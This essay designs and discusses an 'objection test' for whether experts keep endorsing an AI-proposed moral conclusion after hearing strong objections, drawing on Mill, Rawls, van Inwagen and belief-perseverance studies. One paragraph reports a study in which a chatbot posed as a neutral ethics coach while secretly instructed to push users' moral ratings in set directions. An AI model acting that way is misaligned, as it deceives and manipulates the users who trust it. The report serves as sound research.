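# Testing whether experts who accept a surprising moral conclusion still accept it after hearing the strongest objections

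## The test in outline: accept, hear the objections, answer again

An objection test checks how much it means when experts accept a surprising moral conclusion. The organisers show the experts who accepted it the strongest objections anyone can find, then ask whether they still accept it. The test would matter most if an AI system argued for a moral conclusion that people had missed, because nobody could look up whether the system was right.

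Other fields offer some way to check an answer. Strohmaier's *AI for Philosophy* (2026) cites AI systems that disproved a long-standing conjecture in discrete geometry and developed a new algorithm for multiplying four-by-four matrices. A mathematician can go through the disproof, and a programmer can run the algorithm. As of October 2026, Strohmaier knew of no well-documented case of an AI system solving a problem in philosophy, so AI has no track record there either. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes a further difficulty for ethics. Long-range forecasts are also hard to judge, but researchers can at least score older or shorter-range forecasts of the same kind. Ethics never provides such feedback. Researchers can observe which views philosophers come to share, but that doesn't settle whether those views are right.

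Since there is no answer key, one proposed sign of a real insight is that experts accept the conclusion after weighing it against their principles and their judgments about cases. Philosophers call the end point of this weighing reflective equilibrium. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) relies on a related idea. After the program AlphaGo beat the best Go players, professionals began to study and adopt its moves. Lu suggests that if an AI's moral responses were novel, and if human moral agents could learn from them and did, the best explanation would be that the AI had moral capacities of its own. This is a weaker claim than that the AI's conclusions are true. The comparison with Go doesn't extend to truth, because players who copied AlphaGo's moves could find out whether they won more games, but an ethicist who adopts an AI's principle has no similar way to check it.

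### Why one acceptance shows little

An expert may accept an argument partly because it is well written. When a respected colleague writes an article, the wording reflects the colleague's effort and trained sense of how to put things, which gives a reader some reason to take it seriously. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that prose from a language model gives readers less of that evidence. It grants that whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a reader still has to judge whether the argument is sound, and good prose used to help a little with that.

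Conversation with a model can also shift moral judgments in whichever direction the model's operators choose. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that posed as a neutral ethics coach and had five minutes to discuss an immoral event that the user had already rated from 1 to 9. Its hidden instructions were to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, so the direction depended on the user's first rating and not on the merits of the case. The paper reports that the changes lasted. Ethicists reading a written argument may be harder to move than users in a short chat, but until somebody shows that they are, their agreement after contact with a persuasive system is weak evidence.

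Experts also have to come up with their own replies when an argument is new, perhaps in an afternoon, because they can't rely on the standard replies they know for familiar arguments. The history of philosophy suggests that even very good philosophers do this badly. Mizrahi's *The Problem of Unconceived Objections* collects cases in which able people defended a theory and missed a serious objection that someone else found later. Bertrand Russell published his description theory of proper names in 1905, and Saul Kripke raised what many philosophers now think are serious objections to it in work that Mizrahi dates to 1980. A. J. Ayer defended the verification principle, a proposed criterion of meaning, in 1936 and again in 1946, and Alonzo Church's objection followed in 1949.

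Mizrahi concludes that we should probably not believe our present philosophical theories. The list is too weak to support that conclusion, since it includes only theories that ran into trouble and so is little evidence of how often that happens. It does show that capable people can accept a theory decades before the objection that matters appears. An objection test is meant to shorten that delay, but it is limited to the objections its human critics and models can produce.

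### The steps

The full design runs as follows.

1. The *proposing model*, the AI system that came up with the conclusion, states it in a sentence or two and gives its argument. The organisers fix both texts, so that everyone judges the same thing.
2. Experts read the argument separately and say whether the conclusion is correct and how confident they are. An *endorsement* is an expert's recorded judgment that the conclusion is correct, with a stated confidence. An expert who gives one is an *endorser*.
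3. Human critics, or a second AI system called the *objecting model*, write the strongest case against the conclusion. They *steelman* each objection, which means putting it in the strongest form its best defenders would recognise.
4. The endorsers read these objections and answer the original question again, with the same wording and the same confidence scale.
5. Some weeks later they answer once more. An answer given on the spot may owe something to whatever the expert read last, or to a reluctance to back down in front of the organisers.

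A control group of endorsers who see no objections belongs in any serious version, because people change their answers for all sorts of reasons.

Who counts as an expert is partly a matter of convention. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning in language models, the researchers looked for people with a PhD relating to moral philosophy or equivalent experience. That seems a workable standard, though it ensures only that the endorsers know the literature, not that they are right.

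The objecting model should be a different system from the proposing model, or at least a separate one with no incentive to defend the first one's work. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype, Pensatura, that develops arguments and examines objections within one system, and records each argument's premises and how they support its conclusion. This is a sensible way to build an argument, but it would be a weaker test, since a system that overlooked an objection while building the argument may well overlook it again while attacking it. Two models trained on much the same text could also miss the same objection, which is a reason to keep human critics involved.

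It is unclear how good a second model would be at raising objections. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranks models as judges of philosophical arguments and finds that newer and larger ones are generally better. The paper also raises the worry that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. When the conclusion is surprising, this worry applies mainly to the model proposing it, because the objecting model will usually be defending what most people already think.

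### A running example: Singer on famine relief

Singer's (1972) argument in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* can illustrate the steps. He wrote it while nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. Singer assumes that suffering and death from such causes are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. People in rich countries can also prevent deaths, by giving away money they would otherwise spend on things like new clothes that they want only for looks. Singer concludes that giving this money away is a duty, though most people call it charity, and that failing to give is wrong in a way comparable to leaving the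 child in the pond.

Singer also has a moderate version of the principle, which requires us to prevent something *very* bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The difference matters for scoring answers.

Three objections have followed the argument from the start, and Singer answers each of them in the essay.

One objection is that the child is close by while the refugee is thousands of miles away. Singer replies that any principle of impartiality rules out discounting people because of distance. Distance used to matter in practice, because it was hard to know what distant people needed or to get it to them, but relief organisations with staff in the area have mostly removed that excuse.

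One objection is that millions of others could help as well. If everyone in my position gave £5, there would be enough, so I owe no more than £5. Singer replies that this would follow only if everyone actually gave £5, and they won't. Nor does a bystander at the pond have less of a duty to help because other bystanders are doing nothing.

The third objection, which philosophers call the demandingness objection, is that the argument would require us to give too much. On the strong principle, we should keep giving until giving more would cause us or our dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave a donor not much better off than a refugee. Singer accepts this consequence but thinks it counts against our ordinary standards, not against the argument. How convincing a reader finds this objection will depend heavily on how much weight she gives to common moral opinion as evidence,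 and competent philosophers differ on that.

Later critics have raised more objections. The utilitarianism.net *Study Guide* to the essay has sections on salience, repeatability and emergencies. Roughly, the objections are that a child in front of us holds our attention more than a distant stranger does, that a pond rescue happens once while appeals for aid never stop, and that a duty to help in a sudden emergency may not extend to an ongoing condition like poverty.

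The example only illustrates how to classify the answers, because the argument is already well known. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* describes the essay as very influential and credits it with inspiring the modern effective giving movement. Any current language model or moral philosopher will have encountered the argument and its critics many times. A model that produced the argument today would therefore show no insight, and an ethicist who accepts it has probably already heard the objections.

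### Survival, partial retreat and reversal

Suppose the fixed conclusion is "It is wrong for affluent people to buy luxuries when the money could go to famine relief." An ethicist endorses it with 80 per cent confidence and then reads the demandingness objection in its strongest form.

If she still accepts the sentence, the result is a *survival*. If she now thinks it is false or is undecided, the result is a *reversal*. In a *partial retreat*, she either becomes less confident, accepting the sentence with 60 per cent confidence instead of 80, or moves to a weaker claim, such as that affluent people ought to give a modest share of their income and may spend the rest as they like. When the organisers need a simple count, they count the loss of confidence as a survival and the move to a weaker claim as a reversal, because in the second case she has given up the sentence she endorsed. They should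 still report partial retreats separately, because an expert who has moved from Singer's conclusion to a modest duty of giving does not think that giving is optional.

Singer's later postscript shows why the test should record more than a yes or no. The philosopher John Arthur had objected that the argument depends on what counts as morally significant. Singer conceded that a person could think it morally significant to be fashionably dressed without being obviously irrational, and that the moderate principle was therefore too weak because it excused people too easily. He kept the strong principle and the conclusion, so a yes-or-no record would show no change. But he had offered the moderate principle to readers who found the strong one too demanding, and those readers have lost some of their reason to agree with him.

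### The experts who said no

The organisers send the objections only to experts who accepted the conclusion. Sending them to experts who rejected it would test very little, because it would give those experts more reasons for what they already think. Testing whether a rejection is well founded would also be worthwhile, but that is a separate test, for which the organisers would need the strongest replies on the conclusion's behalf.

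Following up only with the experts who endorse a conclusion can give a misleading picture of expert opinion. Suppose 40 experts read an argument, 12 endorse its conclusion, and 9 of the 12 still accept it after hearing the objections. The survival rate of 75 per cent sounds impressive, but those 9 are fewer than a quarter of the experts who took part. Now suppose that 6 of the 28 who said no had misread a premise, and that a good reply would have persuaded them. Acceptance would then be 15 out of 40. A test confined to endorsers can't find those 6, because it can't record an increase in acceptance.

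Endorsers are also a selected group. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, will accept Singer's conclusion more readily than most, though he hoped to persuade others too. They have also long known about the demandingness objection and kept their view despite it. If most endorsers are utilitarians, a high survival rate may be due mainly to their utilitarianism.

Some experts may also reject a conclusion for reasons that have little to do with the argument. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written them. They guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time. They agreed less with moral judgments that they believed came from an AI. If experts behave the same way, some will reject a sound conclusion because they believe a model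 proposed it, before anyone has raised an objection.

### What researchers have and haven't run

A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no published study that ran this whole design on moral experts, though several come close in different ways.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) is the closest study in form to this test. Participants judged whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five. Whether they said yes or no, they then read aloud a counterargument to their answer that GPT-4o had written in advance, judged the case again, and rated how persuasive the counterargument was. This is a small version of steps 2 to 4, and it shows that the sequence is practical. However, the participants were older adults with no claim to expertise in ethics, and the view they heard challenged was their own first reaction to a dilemma, not a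 conclusion that a model had argued them into. So the results are weak evidence of how an ethicist would treat an argument that she had examined and accepted.

Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports on a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised philosophical responses and gave interviews about AI in philosophical discussion. As the scholars grew more familiar with the technology, they gave it more credit for formal competence but drew sharper limits around what they regarded as genuine philosophical thinking. The study was small, and it tracked their attitudes to AI over time, not whether they kept endorsing a conclusion after hearing objections to it. Still, it suggests that some philosophers would be wary of a proposing model's argument. In *MoReBench*, experts helped to build a test for models and were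 not tested themselves.

More work is on the way, and a study closer to the full design could already exist that a search missed. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, mentions several efforts to test how well AI systems do philosophy. One likely source of material is the *AI Philosophy Competition*, for which entrants submitted essays written mainly by AI, along with a report on how they produced them. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the judges, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, are due to announce results at the end of January. Judges can think an essay is good without accepting its conclusion, but if any of them come to believe something new about ethics, someone could record the belief and how sure they are of it, then look for objections.

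## What holding firm against objections is supposed to show

An objection test rests on the assumption that a conclusion deserves more trust once its endorsers have heard the case against it and kept their view. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of this assumption in *On Liberty* (1859), where he was arguing against censorship. He pointed out that people admit they are fallible, yet few take any precaution against being wrong about the things they feel sure of. As a precaution, he recommended letting everyone attack what we believe. If nobody succeeds, we have some reason to rely on the belief, which we would lack if we had protected it from attack. Mill gave the example of the Catholic Church, which listens to a devil's advocate before it declares anyone a saint.

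Mill didn't think this produced certainty. If critics try and fail, he wrote, "we are far enough from certainty still", though we have done the best we can. He used Newton's physics as an example of a theory that deserved more confidence because people were free to question it. It had withstood more than 170 years of questioning when Mill wrote, but Einstein's physics later replaced it. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, gives a similar example. Nineteenth-century physicists had such good evidence for the ether, a medium they thought carried light, that rejecting it would plausibly have been irrational, even though the ether doesn't exist. Ballantyne also argues that agreement among experts is neither necessary nor sufficient for a conclusive argument, because experts can share a bias and some can miss the force of a good argument. So a survival rate of 100 per cent wouldn't prove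 a moral conclusion.

Mill also thought we should hear objections from people who believe them and "do their very utmost for them", not just from our own teachers, who will supply the refutations along with them. Where no such people exist, he said, we must invent the strongest case ourselves. He also thought that someone who can't answer the other side has no ground for preferring her own opinion and ought to suspend judgment. This last requirement is stricter than survival as defined here. An ethicist who reads the demandingness objection to Singer, can think of no reply and still marks the conclusion as correct has survived, but she fails Mill's test. To apply his standard, the organisers would have to ask her what is wrong with the objection.

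Mizrahi points out that defending a claim against objections is not the same as supporting it. For example, nobody can refute the claim that the number of stars in the galaxy is even, but there is no reason to believe it. Mill would reply that morals are different, because most of the case for a disputed moral opinion involves explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals. That seems right when the opinion has few rivals and already has some support. In an objection test, the proposing model's argument has to provide that support, so the critics should attack the argument as well as the conclusion.

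### Weighing the conclusion against its rivals

The political philosopher John Rawls described how a person might scrutinize her own moral views in this way. As Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, she begins with her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that fit these judgments, and revises one or the other where they conflict. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she only makes her existing views consistent. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She may end up with very different views from those she started with.

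Rawls's ideal was to find the moral conceptions that "would survive the rational consideration of all feasible conceptions" and of all reasonable arguments for them (quoted in the course handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?*, 2007). Nobody can consider them all. Rawls himself compared his theory of justice with only a few familiar alternatives, and an objection test covers far fewer of the possible conceptions and arguments than he did.

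His version suggests more plainly than Mill's that the endorsers should read about rival conclusions and the best arguments for them, as well as about faults in the one they accepted. An ethicist may dismiss the demandingness objection because she has no better principle to replace Singer's. Suppose the organisers also show her a worked-out theory on which each person owes only a fair share of the total that famine relief requires. If she still prefers Singer's principle, she will have chosen it over a specific alternative.

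The main difficulty is that careful people can reach different equilibria, and so can one person at different times. Rawls accepted this and allowed that the course of reflection could affect where someone ends up. Knight cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The method also doesn't guarantee a sane result. Someone utterly convinced that morality requires random killing might keep that conviction throughout. Defenders compare him to a creationist who follows every laboratory procedure but still gets absurd findings because of the beliefs he started with.

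That is a fair defence of the method, but it limits what others can infer when an expert still accepts a conclusion after hearing the objections. Thomas Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, says we can accept that someone sought it conscientiously without accepting that her principles are justified. So when one expert keeps the conclusion, we learn mainly about that expert. It would be more impressive if a utilitarian, a Kantian and someone with no moral theory all accepted the conclusion and then kept it, because they would have had different reasons to give it up.

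### Van Inwagen's neutral audience

Peter van Inwagen asks what an argument would do to an audience, which is closer to what the organisers of a test can observe. In *The Problem of Evil* (2005), he imagines a debate before an audience of agnostics, in which an atheist argues from the existence of evil that there is no God, and a theist objects. Everyone in the hall is highly intelligent, well informed and tireless, and the agnostics want the truth without caring which side has it. Because the debaters are not trying to convert each other, the atheist can use premises that the theist rejects, as long as the agnostics would accept them. The theist only has to keep the agnostics from becoming atheists.

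A year later, in a book of the same title, van Inwagen turned this into a general criterion. An argument for a claim succeeds if and only if, under ideal conditions, a proponent could use it to convince neutral agnostics of the claim while an ideal opponent does everything possible to stop her. The agnostics are neutral in that they don't start out thinking either side is more likely to be right.

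Van Inwagen adopted this criterion after rejecting two stricter ones. The first counts an argument as successful only if it would convince every sane and rational person. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, recall Robert Nozick's remark that as a young man he thought an adequate argument should kill anyone who understood the premises and refused the conclusion. The second requires the argument to convert an ideal opponent. Van Inwagen doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could convert a determined opponent, however rational.

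Yet he concluded that practically all such arguments fail his own criterion too. He took the long-running debates among philosophers and their graduate students to be a fair approximation of ideal debates, which don't exist. If any argument in those debates could convert ideal agnostics, its conclusion would probably be much more widely accepted than any substantive philosophical thesis is. He counted his own arguments about free will among the failures. By this reasoning, an argument for a moral conclusion that kept dividing ethicists would also fail, no matter how many of the conclusion's endorsers held firm.

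Fischer and Tognazzini are puzzled that van Inwagen rejected the strict standards because no argument could meet them, and then kept one with the same result. They suggest that an argument might succeed to some degree if it makes a neutral listener more inclined to accept the conclusion, even if she remains undecided. William Hasker, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a similar case. Agnostics who began at even odds might come to think atheism considerably more probable without quite believing it, and few people would then call the atheist's argument a failure. Fischer and Tognazzini admit that their proposal needs work, because even a poor argument for a claim that is very likely true anyway might move someone who started at exactly even odds.

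Hanna (2014) makes a different objection in *Philosophical success*, that van Inwagen never settles how much evidence the agnostics would demand. He often compares them to a criminal jury, which suggests proof beyond reasonable doubt. But a jury decides whether to hold someone criminally liable, while the agnostics only decide what to believe, so a weaker standard might do, such as whether the conclusion is more likely true than not, or substantially more likely. Hanna also thinks that unbiased, equally able people can still have different intuitions, so we shouldn't expect the agnostics to all respond alike.

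Hanna's alternative is that an argument succeeds if *enough* of the ideal audience would judge that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. The appropriate standard is the weakest one that would allow the argument to give people knowledge of the conclusion if the conclusion were true. Hanna doesn't say how many people are enough, but he argues against requiring a very high share, because the stricter the rule, the more likely it is that the argument for it fails by its own standard. For example, someone who insists that a philosophical argument must persuade more than 70 per cent of philosophers needs an argument for that rule that would persuade more than 70 per cent of them, and Hanna doubts that she has one.

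Hanna's criterion is more useful for running a test because it allows for degrees of success, so a divided panel isn't automatically a failure. But it offers no threshold. Organisers would have to choose one before they saw the results, and they should admit that it was a choice.

### What changes when the audience has already accepted

Unlike a neutral agnostic, who hears both sides before she makes up her mind, an endorser accepts the conclusion after hearing one side, so the objections have to change a view she already holds. The critics are then in something like the position van Inwagen thought hopeless, where an argument succeeds only if it converts an opponent. If he was right about how rarely that happens, most endorsers will still accept the conclusion after hearing the objections, whether or not it is sound.

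The comparison is not exact, since someone who accepted a new argument last week is hardly a determined opponent of its critics. Still, it suggests that organisers should give less weight to an endorser keeping her view than to a neutral listener being converted. By the same reasoning, a reversal should count for more, because the endorser had some reason to resist. But in the ideal debate a skilled proponent can answer each objection, whereas in the basic test the endorser has to come up with her own answers, so some reversals will show only that she couldn't think of a reply at the time.

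Organisers could get closer to van Inwagen's debate by recruiting undecided ethicists and having them read the argument and the objections together before answering. Hasker thinks perfectly neutral people are a myth, and van Inwagen wrote as if there might not be any. But undecided readers would at least not be defending an answer they had already given.

The share of experts who accept a view can depend heavily on which experts are asked. In survey figures that Hanna quotes, 72.8 per cent of philosophy faculty accepted or leaned towards atheism, while 72.3 per cent of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists tend to know the arguments better, but theists may also be more likely to take up the subject, so expertise may not fully explain the difference. The same doubt applies to any panel of endorsers.

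An endorser who holds firm may also be relying on something other than the argument she was given. In *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success*, David Alexander considers two ideal debaters who present everything they have and still leave the agnostics agnostic. If either debater had a further argument, she could present it and win, so Alexander infers that she must believe her side because of something other than argument. The same goes for an endorser who holds firm after reading texts that leave capable, undecided readers unmoved. She may have a strong intuition about the drowning child, or she may dislike admitting a mistake. An intuition can be respectable evidence in ethics, but if that is why she holds firm, her continued endorsement supports the intuition and gives little support to the proposing model's argument.

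### Could the test have caught a mistake?

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, held that a theory gains credit from passing a test only if the test was a sincere attempt to refute it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, made the idea more exact in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). On her account, a claim has passed a *severe test* when the result fits the claim and would probably have fitted much less well if the claim were false. For example, if a proofreader returns a page with no corrections, that is good evidence that the page is clean if she usually catches errors, but almost no evidence if she was half asleep.

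An objection test is severe only if experts who endorse a flawed conclusion would probably give it up. This requires critics to find the flaw, and the endorser to see why it matters and be willing to say she was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that critics find the flaw in 60 per cent of flawed conclusions, that endorsers who read about it see why it matters 70 per cent of the time, and that half of those who see this change their answer. Then 21 per cent of mistaken endorsements would be withdrawn (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5) and 79 per cent would survive.

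If endorsers of sound conclusions hold firm 90 per cent of the time and endorsers of mistaken ones 79 per cent, holding firm is only weak evidence that a conclusion is sound. The likelihood ratio is 90/79, or about 1.1. Better critics alone wouldn't solve the problem. Even if they found the flaw every time, the test would catch only 35 per cent of mistaken endorsements, because so many endorsers would miss the point or refuse to concede it.

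Mayo's idea also makes Mill's argument more precise. Mill could assume that the whole world would keep attacking an opinion for generations, and that over that time somebody would probably find the flaw and somebody would admit it. An objection test has a handful of critics and perhaps one afternoon, so it justifies trust only to the extent that it is good at catching mistakes. Organisers can't take that for granted.

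### Objections that nobody has raised

Mizrahi's examples show that a serious objection can arrive decades late. In his book *Knowing Our Limits* (2019), Nathan Ballantyne considers how that possibility should affect our confidence now, and Fantl's review of the book sets out the argument. It often seems to be a historical accident that nobody has produced a devastating objection to something we believe. If a few other people had gone into the field, one of them might have. Ballantyne thinks we should be less confident unless we have some reason to discount this possibility. Someone might also have answered the imaginary objection, but that doesn't help, because we can't tell whether the objection or the answer would have been right.

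Ballantyne treats *unpossessed evidence* as a separate problem. This is existing evidence that we haven't examined, such as a shelf of books against our view. An objection test addresses this problem fairly directly, since the organisers can read such books and show endorsers the best evidence they find. It helps with unimagined objections only to the extent that the critics think of new ones.

Missing evidence should lower an endorser's confidence to the extent that it is likely to contain something damaging. A person who has read almost none of the medical research on smoking needn't doubt that smoking harms the lungs, because many competent people have looked for contrary evidence. But hardly anyone has looked for evidence against an argument that a model produced last month. The worry is therefore most serious for novel conclusions, which objection tests are meant to examine.

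Unpossessed evidence may also do less harm than Ballantyne supposes. The philosopher Gilbert Harman described a woman who reads a true report that a political leader has been assassinated but misses the false denials that everyone around her has seen. Many philosophers agree with Harman that she doesn't know the leader was assassinated. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues that Harman's cases were meant to show a loss of knowledge, not of justification. If that is right, an endorser could be reasonable in accepting a conclusion even though an objection she has never met prevents her from knowing it. If her endorsement survives the objections she does hear, that could then be evidence that she is reasonable, even when it is poor evidence that she knows the conclusion is true.

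Fantl replies to Ballantyne that we can sometimes dismiss an objection without finding the mistake in it. Suppose someone shows me a trick proof that 2 equals 1, and I can't see that it divides by zero. I am still entitled to think it contains an error, because everything else I know counts against the result. This conflicts somewhat with Mill, who wanted us to be able to answer the other side, but Fantl is clearly right about the arithmetic case.

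But people who endorse a surprising moral conclusion are less able to give this reply. The conclusion surprised them because most of what they believed before reading the model's argument counted against it. An ethicist who rejects a clever argument for infanticide without finding the false premise can appeal to many other moral judgments. Someone who has just accepted a surprising conclusion may have only the new argument to appeal to, and the objection is to that argument.

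### Dismissing objections in advance

An endorser might also think she needn't weigh objections at all. Saul Kripke devised a puzzle about this idea, now called the dogmatism paradox, which Harman published in *Thought* (1973).

1. She knows that the conclusion is true.
2. If the conclusion is true, any evidence against it is misleading.
3. So she knows that any evidence against it is misleading.
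4. She should disregard evidence that she knows to be misleading.
5. So she should disregard all evidence against the conclusion.

Each step looks harmless, but together they would permit anyone who knows something to ignore objections to it. Harman answers that knowledge can be lost. After reading a serious objection, the endorser may no longer know that the conclusion is true, and then she can't use step 1 to dismiss the objection. This seems to deal with evidence she has already encountered. It less clearly deals with a case Kripke also discussed, where someone who knows something resolves beforehand to avoid whatever might change her mind.

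Although a test keeps endorsers from avoiding the objections, they can still decide in advance not to change their minds. The organisers can partly address this by using the endorsers' stated confidence. An endorser who says she is 80 per cent confident has allowed a one in five chance that she is wrong, so she can hardly claim the knowledge that step 1 requires. If she then dismisses every objection as obviously misleading, the organisers learn nothing about the conclusion from her answer. Fantl's defence is different because his defender weighs the objection and could find that it outweighs the rest of her evidence.

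### Ignoring clever arguments

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends another way of holding firm in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He describes being convinced by unorthodox histories of the ancient world, then by the rebuttals, then by the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He decided that in this field, being convinced by an argument was poor evidence that it was right, and that he would do better to stick with the mainstream view. He applies this mainly to subjects he knows little about. He also thinks many people are right to ignore arguments they can't refute.

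This is a serious challenge to any test that uses persuasion as a measure. Someone who is persuaded by whichever text she read last will endorse the conclusion, abandon it when she reads the objections, and take it up again if the organisers show her a reply. None of her three answers would be evidence for or against the argument. Moral philosophers have more practice in their field than Alexander had in ancient history, so they may be less easily swayed. But they get so little feedback in ethics that they may not know how easily swayed they are.

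But Alexander's policy doesn't justify an endorser in ignoring the objections. She first accepted a clever argument for a surprising conclusion. If she distrusts clever arguments in general, she should distrust that one too and return to her earlier view. The policy is a better defence for the experts who never endorsed the conclusion. Some of them may have found no flaw in the model's argument and still reasonably declined to accept it.

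### If there are no moral facts

The reasoning so far assumes that a moral conclusion can be right or wrong. Some philosophers deny that there are objective moral facts. If they are correct, it is hard to see how experts' continued acceptance of a conclusion after hearing objections could be evidence of such a fact.

Rawls described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" and said that it didn't presuppose objective moral truths. The objection test can be interpreted the same way. An expert's endorsement would then be mistaken if she would give it up after considering all the rival views and all the reasonable arguments. People make such mistakes whether or not there are moral facts, because they can easily misjudge what their own values commit them to. An objection test could still be severe or lax at catching these mistakes.

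If experts still accept the conclusion after hearing the objections, that would then support a narrower claim about what people with certain starting points would go on accepting. Someone who believes in moral facts could still treat the result as some evidence of truth if she also thought that careful reflection tends to lead people towards those facts. She would need to argue for that separately, because the test can't show it.

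The narrower claim might be enough for many practical purposes. A hospital deciding whether to act on a model's moral advice would want to know whether its own ethicists would regret the decision after hearing the other side. It could find that out without settling whether moral facts exist.

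## Recording the first endorsement without hardening it

The organisers need to ask each expert what she thinks before she sees the objections, but asking can affect what she says later. An expert who has written and signed a page on why a conclusion is right may find it harder to give up than one who only ticked a box. If so, some experts would still accept the conclusion after hearing the objections because of the questionnaire, not because of the conclusion's merits.

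### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

*Belief perseverance* is the tendency to keep a belief after someone has removed or refuted its original support. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated it with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then heard that they had done well or badly. The researchers later explained that they had chosen this feedback at random in advance. The participants understood this, but the feedback still affected their ratings of their ability and their expectations of future performance. When the researchers also described how such impressions persist, the false self-assessments generally disappeared.

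Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, looked for the same effect in a general theory based on very little evidence. Stanford undergraduates read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and saw how each had chosen between a risky and a cautious option in five dilemmas. The successful firefighter took risks in the version given to half of the students and was cautious in the version given to the other half. The researchers later revealed that they had made up both cases.

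In the second of two experiments, some students explained the link in writing before they learned that the cases were invented. Others learned this without having written anything, and a third group never learned it. All three groups then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. The table gives the average estimate for good firefighters minus the average for bad ones, in percentage points. Each average comes from only ten students.

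| | Saw risk-taking succeed | Saw caution succeed | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the cases were invented | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Learned it, no written explanation | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Learned it after writing an explanation | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

Withdrawing the evidence removed more than half of the gap among students who had written nothing, but only about a sixth among those who had written an explanation. Writing made a statistically significant difference on this measure and on all three of the study's measures combined, but not on one of the other two alone.

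Anderson and colleagues think an explanation lasts because it doesn't depend on the cases that prompted it. A student who has imagined a brave firefighter rescuing people while a timid colleague stands by can still imagine this after the cases turn out to be fake. The researchers grant that keeping the belief could sometimes be reasonable, because thinking about the cases might bring better evidence to mind. But the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs, so they couldn't both be right.

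The effect also appears in more recent work. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, gave 366 people an invented study suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no link, the average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55. It fell only to 5.10 after the researchers said they had invented the study.

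Perseverance isn't inevitable, however. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led people to believe in events that had never happened to them. The share who believed fell from 52 per cent to 6.8 per cent straight after the debriefing and was 8 per cent three days later.

### Written reasons or a bare rating

A written defence of the conclusion would show the organisers whether the expert had understood the argument, and show the critics which premise she relied on. From a rating alone, nobody could tell whether she had misread a premise.

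The firefighter experiments are a reason not to ask experts to defend the conclusion when they first endorse it. Suppose an ethicist writes a page on why Singer is right that buying luxuries is wrong when the money could relieve famine. While writing, she thinks of another reason, that luxuries rarely make people happier for long. Critics then find a serious fault in the comparison between the famine and the drowning child. She may keep the conclusion because of her additional reason, which nobody has examined. That could be sensible, but it would not count in favour of the proposing model's argument.

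Asking experts to summarise the model's argument may be safer than asking them to defend it. In the first firefighter experiment, every student had to write something, but those who gave a general account of why risk-taking or caution helps held on to their belief more than those who only restated what the two cases showed. This pattern was weaker and not statistically significant in the second experiment, so the evidence is thin. Still, organisers lose little by asking for a summary that doesn't say whether the expert agrees. If critics need to know which premises matter most to the endorsers, the organisers can list the premises and ask them to rate the importance of each.

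A very long defence might even have the opposite effect. In another experiment, people who listed many reasons for a reported outcome believed in it less after the debriefing than people who listed only a few, perhaps because they had struggled to find so many. Organisers can't rely on this with professional philosophers, who may find many reasons easily.

The organisers can wait until the endorser has given her last answer before asking for her full defence. By then she may have forgotten some of her original reasons or replaced them with better ones, which is a loss if the organisers want to know why she first agreed. I think that loss is worth accepting, because a reconstructed account of her reasons does less damage than a survival rate inflated by the questionnaire.

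### Private or signed answers

Signing an answer could make people more reluctant to change it. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) reports an experiment in which 101 students in New York matched the lengths of lines. On two-thirds of the judgments, the other participants appeared to agree on a plainly wrong answer. In the anonymous version, each student sat behind a partition and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel, which the researchers controlled.

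Students who wrote nothing down before seeing the lights made an average of 5.92 errors by following the group. The average was 3.90 for students who first wrote their own answer on a pad and wiped it clean after each judgment, and 1.38 for those who wrote on a sheet that they would sign and hand in. Students who wrote on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect averaged 1.37. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that these students had treated the sheet as public because other people might see what was on it.

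Holding firm was the right choice in this experiment because the students had seen correctly and the group was wrong. But a signature probably also makes people stick to a mistaken answer, and in an objection test nobody knows which answers are mistaken. The size of the effect may also differ, because the students were resisting other people's opinions, whereas endorsers will be reading arguments.

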